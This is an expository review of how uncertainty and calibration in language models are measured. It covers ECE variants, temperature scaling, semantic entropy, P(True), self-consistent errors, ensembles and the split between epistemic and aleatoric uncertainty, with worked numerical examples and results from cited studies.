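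ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 had been given 0.7 instead, the ECE would still be 0.06, but people would trust those answers too little rather than too much.

One way to improve binning is to let the data determine the number of bins. *ECESweep* does this by adding bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its calibration measurements. *SmoothECE*, one of the measures in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), replaces bins with weighted averages that give the most weight to answers with similar confidence.

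In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) also measure calibration without bins. They sort the answers by confidence, compute each answer's error (its outcome minus its confidence), and average the products of neighbouring errors. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average out to zero. If the model is overconfident in some range, errors there are negative on average, so their products are positive on average. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, the expected product at both confidence levels is 0.01, the square of the true gap of 0.10, so the gaps don't cancel.

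V-ECE learns a correction to the confidence from most of the answers, then measures how much that correction improves a proper score on the rest. A poor correction captures less of the calibration error, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error on yes-or-no predictions, and it can measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

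Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible model, however many answers it uses. A model might be overconfident when its confidence is 0.8200 and underconfident when it is 0.8201, and any method that avoids this problem has to assume that real models' calibration doesn't change so abruptly.

### Temperature scaling

The standard way to correct a miscalibrated model is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers that it did not see in training, then pick the temperature T in the softmax formula that gives the lowest log loss.

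This single number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier with 110 layers. It helped less with a program that sorted news articles by topic, where the ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes how researchers have since applied the method to language models in much the same way. Mattei and Loureiro also note that if the model gets every calibration question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which means complete certainty. With a small set of questions, a perfect score could easily be luck.

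Suppose the 100 questions in the worked example each had two options. The best T is then about 1.55, which lowers the confidence of 0.9 to 0.80 and the confidence of 0.6 to 0.56. The ECE falls from 0.06 to 0.017. It doesn't reach zero because the same T applies to every answer, so correcting the 0.9 answers also lowers the confidence of the 0.6 answers, which were already well calibrated.

The AUROC stays at 0.62, and no choice of T could change it. With two options, the confidence depends only on the gap Δ between the larger and the smaller logit:

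confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence, because a larger gap means a higher confidence at any positive T. It can bring confidence closer to accuracy, but it doesn't improve how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

With three or more options, changing the temperature T can change how questions rank by confidence, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one question and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3, so the order reverses. The chosen answer to each question still stays the same.

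### Grading free-text answers

Except for the log loss fit used in temperature scaling, all of these measures need only a confidence for each answer and a record of whether the answer is correct. For many tests, a program can check correctness by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key or running a piece of code to see if it works. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most benchmarks therefore already contain what a calibration score requires. Yet they found no calibration scores in the technical reports they examined for recent releases from nine model families.

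Free-text answers are harder to grade. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, though many people guess Sydney" are both right, but a program looking for an exact match would reject the longer one. Researchers can instead use human graders, programs that measure word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers group answers that have the same meaning and split long responses into separate factual claims. Neither step helps much with a request for a poem, which has no correct answer.

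Graders make mistakes, and these mistakes distort calibration in a predictable way. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give a formula for the accuracy that a grader will measure at any level of confidence:

measured accuracy = a + (b − a) × true accuracy

Here a is the probability that the grader passes a wrong answer, and b is the probability that it passes a right one. If the grader is correct 90% of the time on both right and wrong answers, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. In the worked example, the measured accuracy of the 0.9 answers then drops from 0.80 to 0.74, and that of the 0.6 answers from 0.60 to 0.58. The ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.104. A lenient grader that passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones would measure an accuracy of exactly 0.9 for the 0.9 answers, so the results would no longer show the model's overconfidence.

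Grading more answers does not remove this bias, and a majority vote among graders generally doesn't either. If a and b are known, inverting the formula removes it: (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.80. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate a and b from the pattern of agreement among several graders, provided that the graders err independently and their errors don't depend on the model's confidence.

That last condition often fails. Multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look uncertain. If a grader also tends to mark long answers as wrong, the confidence measure will seem to detect errors when it has only detected length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that this shared dependence on length explains at least part of the bias in such comparisons. When people checked 450 answers, language models used as graders agreed best with their judgments.

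The same paper describes AUROC as noisy but unbiased when grading errors are random. That is true when comparing methods, but random errors pull each method's score towards 0.5. The grader that is correct 90% of the time would lower the AUROC in the worked example from 0.62 to 0.59.

### One response or many

An image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture, but a language model that samples its words may give different answers to the same question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes two kinds of calibration. *Response calibration* compares the model's confidence with whether one particular answer is correct. *Capability calibration* compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of answers that would be correct if the model answered the question many times.

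Suppose that a model names Canberra in 60% of its answers and a wrong city in the rest. Its expected accuracy on the question is 0.6. Here is how two ways of assigning confidence compare, using the mean squared error for each target:

| Confidence | Error against each answer's correctness | Error against expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for "Canberra", 0.1 for any other city | 0.006 | 0.174 |
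| 0.6 whatever the answer | 0.24 | 0 |

You need the confidence of 0.1 to judge whether to believe the model's answer of "Sydney", and the 0.6 to judge whether the model is worth asking at all.

Yang and colleagues prove that when confidence is fixed before the model answers, the two errors differ by exactly the variance of correctness, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Even a perfect forecast of the model's ability has an error of 0.24 under response calibration, because no one can predict a random draw in advance.

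To measure expected accuracy, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each question from each of three models. In one test of general knowledge, questions on which a single sampled answer was wrong had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. The correctness of one answer and expected accuracy can therefore give very different forecasts of whether a model will succeed within several attempts. With an expected accuracy of 0.6, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.97, but a forecast based only on the wrong answer "Sydney" would be 0. When the researchers forecast Qwen3-8B's success within 64 attempts on a set of mathematics problems, forecasts based on the correctness of one answer had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.0005 for forecasts based on expected accuracy.

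### Calibration and belief

Expected accuracy applies to a single question, but it measures how often answers are right, not a degree of belief. Calibration itself is a property of many answers, so it cannot show by itself what a model believes about one question. For example, the constant model's 0.72 is perfectly calibrated but contains no information about Canberra in particular.

Calibration metrics cannot reveal contradictory beliefs. Suppose we ask two models about many claims and their negations. The first has a credence of 0.9 in every claim and in its negation. The second is coherent but badly informed. It has a credence of 0.9 in one member of each pair and 0.1 in the other, and it favours the wrong one half the time. Since exactly one member of each pair is true, both models have an ECE of 0.4, a Brier score of 0.41, an AUROC of 0.5 and the same log loss. To tell them apart, we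 have to compare the credences within each pair, which sum to 1.8 in the first model and 1 in the second.

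## Uncertainty in word probabilities and repeated answers

Every calibration measure requires a confidence for each answer, and a language model's text doesn't come with one. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is, or compute a confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words or from how much its answers vary between runs. Some people treat that variation as evidence that the model holds contradictory beliefs.

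### The probability of a whole answer

A model computes the probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a whole answer s to a question x:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × P(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂) × …

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a twelve-token answer only 0.28. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers a per-token probability of 0.9. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note that the correction has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

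Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and 0.2 for "Sydney". The product is 0.19, which reflects the doubt about the city, but the length-normalised figure is 0.76.

Neither version deals with the fact that an answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers:

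| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.25 |
| It's Canberra | 0.20 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

The most probable string is "Sydney", but the model would name Canberra in 60% of its answers. Calculating the probability of a meaning would require adding up the probabilities of every way of expressing it, and there are far too many to list. Kuhn and colleagues therefore judged their method by AUROC, which needs only a ranking, rather than by the Brier score.

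### P(True)

Turning a free-text answer into a choice between two options is one way to avoid the problem of wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question again with that answer as a proposal and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to the first option. It is close to Hofweber and colleagues' definition of credence, with one token for assent and another for dissent.

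The largest model in the study was a base model with 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, its P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

Models of every size judged the answers of smaller models more accurately than their own. That makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are answers it finds plausible. Showing the model several of its samples before asking about one of them considerably improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with long ones such as computer programs. For example, the prompt might list James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice) as ideas for the third US president, followed by a question about whether Monroe is correct.

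### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 written solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy also tended to be higher when more of the samples agreed on the most common answer, so the share that agreed can serve as a measure of confidence.

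They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the solution. Accuracy was 74.1% with length-normalised probabilities, no better than with a plain count, because the model gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability. Accuracy fell to 59.9% with the raw product of the word probabilities, which favours short solutions.

Counting repeated answers works when a program can tell whether two answers match, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. For sentences, the program needs a way to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

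### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues solved this by grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread. The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the fraction of samples that give a particular answer, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is 0 if all the samples agree and 3.32 bits if ten samples all differ.

First, sample some answers. Suppose that ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" come out as "Paris" four times, "It is Paris" three times and "Lyon" three times. If we treat each wording as a separate answer, the shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the entropy is

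0.529 + 0.521 + 0.521 = 1.57 bits

The next step is to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because the word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. A second language model makes these judgments. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of them by hand, 92.7% were right on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In the example, seven samples fall in the Paris group and three in the Lyon group.

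Finally, compute the entropy over the groups, whose shares are 0.7 and 0.3:

0.360 + 0.521 = 0.88 bits

This is the semantic entropy. The other 0.69 bits came only from the choice between "Paris" and "It is Paris". If token probabilities are available, the method can add up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group instead of counting the strings.

Semantic entropy assigns one score to the whole question, so "Paris" and "Lyon" would both get 0.88 bits. The score can flag a question as risky, but it doesn't indicate which answer to believe.

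On trivia questions, ten sampled answers from a 30-billion-parameter model had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the distinct meanings alone reached 0.79, so most of the benefit came from grouping answers by meaning.

In a later, larger study in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tried to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random draw. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. They tested six models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real web searches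 and arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. They withheld the background passages that came with some datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a low temperature to grade.

| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
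| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Unlike semantic entropy, the classifier needed labelled examples, and it did worse on kinds of questions that were absent from its training data. P(True) improved as models grew, so its deficit might be smaller today.

The study also covered longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, which the researchers split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with high average semantic entropy were more likely to be false, and this measure again had a higher AUROC than P(True).

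The grouping step can fail. When asked for the launch date of a British television service, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Sampling ten answers per question also takes a lot of computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that requires less, semantic entropy probes, which estimate the entropy from a model's activations.

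Later results have been more mixed. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595 on a new benchmark. A detector that combined it with 30 other signals, including whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded, reached 0.825 in its best run. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the *Nature* study, which used different models and questions. How well semantic entropy works depends heavily on which kinds of error a test contains.

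### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues made clear that their method would miss mistakes that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They then tested how well several methods could separate right answers from each type of error, using four models and two datasets:

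| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since samples that all agree have zero entropy. The other two rows are more informative because neither method measures agreement, yet both still got worse. Probes on the model's activations did better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested them on the same dataset. So the activations contained some information about these errors that was not apparent from the outputs.

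Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the number of varying errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Different models seldom make the same mistakes, so comparing models can help detect self-consistent errors.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern in post-trained models. More than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted through ten new samples. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, barely above chance. The entropy of the next-token probabilities had higher AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, respectively.

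Arithmetic explains part of that difference. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.96, ten samples will all give that answer 66% of the time. At 0.999, they will all give it 99% of the time. Ten matching samples are therefore weak evidence of which kind of question it is, whereas the token probabilities distinguish the two directly.

Many commercial systems don't provide those probabilities. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 uncertainty methods, but could test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 only with methods that don't need the probabilities. Counting sampled answers works on such systems, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as using probabilities. But ten samples can measure an answer's share only in steps of 0.1, and finer estimates need many more samples.

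### Questions with several right answers

Varied answers don't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Suppose a model is asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and it names the Royalists half the time and the Parliamentarians the other half. Every answer is correct, yet the model's semantic entropy is 1 bit, higher than the 0.88 bits of the model that gets the capital of France wrong in three answers out of ten.

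If a model spreads its probability evenly over N equally good answers, each answer gets 1/N and the entropy is log₂ N. Kadavath and colleagues pass on an extreme case from the researcher Owain Evans, in which a model is asked to name a composite integer from 1 to 100. A model that picked any integer at random would have an entropy of 6.6 bits and would still be right 74% of the time.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured the effect with 539 matched sets of questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, another had several, and a third left out a detail needed to answer it. The main score measures how much the quality of a model's answers improves when it withholds the most uncertain ones. Withholding answers at random scores 0, and withholding them in the ideal order scores 1. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one answer and 0.429 on questions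 with several. All 16 methods did worse on average on questions with several answers, although a few did slightly better on individual models.

The questions with a missing detail caused the opposite problem. Models usually picked one interpretation and stuck to it, so their answers agreed and their uncertainty looked low.

Reducing the samples to one number discards information that could help here. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the content of ten answers to classify the uncertainty as coming from an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. Clarifying the questions reduced uncertainty most in the cases the method had labelled as ambiguous.

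### Do varying answers show conflicting beliefs?

Suppose again that a model answers Paris in seven runs and Lyon in three. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a paper on measuring this kind of spread, treats incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief behind them, rather than as a sign that it believes both.

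Counting a model's repeated answers can't show whether it has one uncertain belief or two contradictory ones. One model might have a single credence of 0.7 in Paris and 0.3 in Lyon, and answer in those proportions. Another might fully believe both claims and answer Paris 70% of the time. The probability of exactly seven Paris answers in ten runs is 0.27 for both models, and they also match on every other possible count. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged, so a thousand runs would be no more useful than ten.

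A language model draws its words at random, so its answers can vary between runs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes this variation without mentioning a second belief. For any question, the model defines one probability distribution over strings. Adding up the probabilities of strings that share a meaning gives one distribution over meanings, which is often well calibrated in base models, and each run is a draw from it. These random draws account for all of the variation, so the hypothesis that the model holds two beliefs needs other evidence.

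The effect of temperature is another reason to doubt that varying answers show conflicting beliefs. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more, and always choosing the most probable token stops them from varying. If the inference were sound, an operator could create or remove a belief by changing a setting that leaves the model itself unchanged.

When the runs include reasoning, a small random difference in the first few words can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different conclusion, because every later token depends on those words. The inference still looks more persuasive in these cases. Wang and colleagues asked PaLM-540B whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The model's most probable answer was yes. Two sampled answers concluded that Albany, New York, is larger, and one of them cited population figures for both cities. None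 of the three answers affirmed both claims. The disagreement may show that the model retrieves different information in different contexts, as it would if it had stored two conflicting facts.

Giving the same answer every time a question is repeated also doesn't show that a model is consistent across contexts. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in every run of a quiz may still name Sydney when writing a travel blog.

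P(True) is more useful here because the model judges each answer separately. The probabilities of sampling Paris and Lyon can't sum to more than 1, but their P(True) values can. Values of 0.7 and 0.3 would fit a single credence. Values of 0.9 for both would be incoherent, since France has only one capital, but they might only reflect a tendency to choose "True". Researchers could check for this by also proposing Marseille, which the model never gave as an answer. If Marseille gets 0.9 as well, the values are evidence of that tendency and not of what the model believes about France's capital.

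## Ensembles, and telling ignorance from ambiguity

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each as the capital of Australia, and does the same for "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" when asked to name a faction in the English Civil War. The probabilities are identical, but the first split reflects missing knowledge, while the second may arise only because both answers are correct. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from a question with several valid or random outcomes is called aleatoric. Better training could remove the uncertainty about the capital, but the question about factions would still have more than one correct answer.

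### Why one prediction isn't enough

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing the model's probabilities, p, with the true distribution of answers, p*:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The aleatoric part, H(p*), is the entropy of the true distribution over answers. The epistemic part, KL(p* ‖ p), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they match. For Australia, the true distribution gives Canberra a probability of 1, so H(p*) is 0 and the epistemic part is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. If both factions' answers are equally good, H(p*) is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0.

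Someone who sees only the model's 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell these cases apart. Tomov and colleagues prove this generally. Whatever probabilities a model gives to K answers, one possible true distribution matches them exactly and another differs from them by at least log K. So no score based only on those probabilities, including semantic entropy, can reliably tell ignorance from ambiguity.

### Measuring disagreement

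An ensemble is a group of models that all answer the same question. If the models learned from the same data, they should agree wherever the data settle the answer, and they may disagree elsewhere. The standard way to measure this splits the entropy of their average prediction into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, explains mutual information as the expected fall in our uncertainty about the answer if we learned which model was the right one to use. Researchers usually take it as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Here are the results for two members and a yes-or-no question, in bits:

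| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Whenever the members' average probability for "yes" is 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. If both members assign 0.5, none of that bit comes from disagreement. If one assigns 0.99 and the other 0.01, about 0.92 of it does. If both assign 0.99, the mutual information is zero, even if the correct answer is "no".

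Some researchers question whether disagreement is the right definition of epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has ruled out every possibility except "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Measuring disagreement gives the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, but counting the remaining explanations gives a value close to zero because only two are left. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how far a question is from the training data, which the example doesn't specify.

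### How to build an ensemble

The simplest method is to train several networks separately, each from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced these "deep ensembles" in 2017. An ensemble of eight networks needs eight times the memory and computation of one, which is rarely practical for a large language model.

Dropout takes much less computation. It switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, and in 2016 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on afterwards, so that each run uses a slightly different network. Developers often release language models with dropout disabled. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) describes how to turn it back on at a 10% rate in the attention components, measure how much the runs disagree on each token, and then restore the original settings.

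The results have been poor. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, trained 19 small models, of at most 355 million parameters, to make true-or-false judgments. They ran each test item 100 times with dropout on. Ten models were less accurate with dropout on than with it off, and the worst fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than guessing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that dropout also failed to show the higher uncertainty it should on inputs far from the training data.

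Most ensembles of large models now share one pretrained network and vary a small addition to it. The most common addition is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices. A typical 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter adds only 65,536. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) trains several adapters and computes the mutual information between their predictions at every token.

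Bayesian methods estimate a probability distribution over a model's weights instead of training a handful of copies. Researchers can't calculate this distribution exactly for large networks, so they approximate it, often for the adapter's weights only. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the adapter's weights after training, while BLoB learns the centre and spread of the distribution during training.

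Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, vary even less. They split each weight matrix into a fixed set of directions and a strength for each direction, and they retrain only the strengths, 4,096 numbers for the matrix above. They compared their method with others on easy school science questions, using LLaMA-2-7B:

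| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 84.7% | 13.4% |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 85.0% | 12.4% |
| Deep ensemble, 3 members | 85.8% | 9.9% |
| LoRA ensemble, 5 members | 86.0% | 9.0% |
| Laplace approximation on an adapter | 85.1% | 5.4% |
| Singular value ensemble, 16 members | 85.8% | 3.8% |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 85.5% | 3.6% |

Several of these figures come from earlier papers, and the ensembles differ in size, so small gaps mean little. The lower ECE also doesn't prove that disagreement between members reveals ignorance, because averaging overconfident predictions makes them less extreme, much as temperature scaling does.

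The shared designs save memory, but they don't all save computation. For eight members built on the language model BERT, Turkoglu and colleagues report 700% more parameters for a deep ensemble, 10.3% more for LoRA and 1% more for their own method. All three need eight times the computation of a single model for each answer.

Good calibration may not carry over to new subjects. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) tested several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, including a Bayesian adapter called *C-LoRA*. After training on elementary science questions, C-LoRA had an ECE of 6.5% on new questions from the same set, but 26.5% on chemistry and 30.3% on physics.

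Researchers can also form an ensemble from existing models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different makers. Its epistemic score is the similarity of a model's answers to one another, minus their similarity to the other models' answers. The score is high for a model that always answers "Sydney" while the others answer "Canberra", and zero for a model whose answers vary in the same way as the others'.

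They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one model. For the same number of samples, adding disagreement between models improved the detection of wrong answers. It helped most with errors that a model makes every time, which repeated sampling from that model fails to detect. Among the 5% of answers that varied least within a model, the models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The score was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer.

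An ensemble can also consist of one model answering several versions of a question. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) mentions a method that creates these versions by adding clarifications to the question. If the model answers each version confidently but the answers differ, the disagreement comes from the question's ambiguity rather than the model's ignorance.

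### How different the members are

An ensemble can reveal only errors that its members don't share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable part of a model's prediction error into a component that disappears after averaging the members and one that remains. The first component measures disagreement, and the second includes every mistake the members share.

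Across several model families, disagreement shrank slowly as models grew. The fitted curves imply that models ten times as large disagree 17% to 37% less. Shared error shrank faster, so the estimated fraction of ignorance that an ensemble reveals grew with model size. How fast it grew depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, which nobody knows exactly.

Members that share much of their training disagree far less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that read text one byte at a time, and made copies of them partway through. The copies then saw the remaining data in different orders. The researchers fitted this formula:

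share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

Copies made halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models. For copies that shared 62.5% of their training, the formula gives a loss of about 70%. LoRA adapters trained from that point disagreed two to four times less than full copies. An ensemble of adapters on one finished model may therefore agree mainly because its members have nearly everything in common.

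A small amount of disagreement between ensemble members can still be useful if it rises on unfamiliar inputs. In an image experiment by Turkoglu and colleagues, the singular value ensemble had much lower mutual information than a deep ensemble. But its mutual information was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar pictures as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for the deep ensemble.

### Substitutes that use one model

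In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one model. It puts an earlier answer into the prompt, asks the question again and measures whether the earlier answer sways the later one. The idea is that a model should ignore the suggestion if it knows the answer.

Suppose a model's first answer is Canberra or Sydney with equal probability, and its second answer always copies the first. The pairs Canberra–Canberra and Sydney–Sydney then have probabilities of 0.5 each, whereas independent answers would give them 0.25 each. The mutual information between the two answers is

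0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit

If mentioning the Royalists leaves the probabilities for the model's next answer about the Civil War at 0.5 and 0.5, the mutual information is 0. In theory, the test can tell ignorance from ambiguity, which a single probability can't do.

In practice, the method works badly on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested it with Qwen3-14B and measured how well it selected answers to withhold, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. On a set of questions of which over half are ambiguous, it scored 0.014, while semantic entropy scored 0.421. On trivia, the scores were 0.204 and 0.641. Tomov and colleagues got better results on trivia but also found the method close to chance on questions with several answers. They argue that its central assumption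 is unrealistic, because other research shows that models often follow information in a prompt even when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

Ahdritz and colleagues used probes instead. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. To label the two kinds of case automatically, they ran a small and a large model on the same text. If the small model was unsure of the next token but the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. They then trained probes to predict this label from the small model's activations alone.

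The probes compared only tokens on which the small model was about equally uncertain, so they couldn't succeed just by measuring its overall uncertainty. For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 65-billion-parameter one as the reference, the AUROC was above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia had an AUROC above 0.8 on code. This suggests that the small model's activations contain some information about whether it lacks knowledge. The labels are imperfect because a question that both models fail to answer counts as ambiguous. The test also left out borderline cases, which made it easier.

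Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that activations can help identify ambiguous questions too. On the set that people had labelled for ambiguity, probes on Llama-3.1-8B separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with about 0.54 for standard uncertainty scores. Adding a prediction of ambiguity to semantic entropy raised its score for detecting Qwen3-14B's errors from 0.421 to 0.513.

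### Does the decomposition separate the two?

Even with an ensemble, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested many methods on photographs and found the two too strongly correlated to capture different things. Kirchhof and colleagues put the rank correlations from that work at 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 means both estimates give the same ranking. They also report that the aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at spotting unfamiliar images, which is supposed to be an epistemic task. Some correlation is unavoidable with these photographs, so the formula doesn't account for all of it.

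Tomov and colleagues tested the decomposition on language models. They needed a true distribution for questions with several answers, so they counted how often Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the subject. For a question asking for one essential component of the "fire triangle", this gave heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. They then checked whether mutual information among three models from different makers ranked questions by true epistemic uncertainty. It scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia with single answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.50 to 0.51 on one set of questions with several answers and 0.58 to 0.60 on another.

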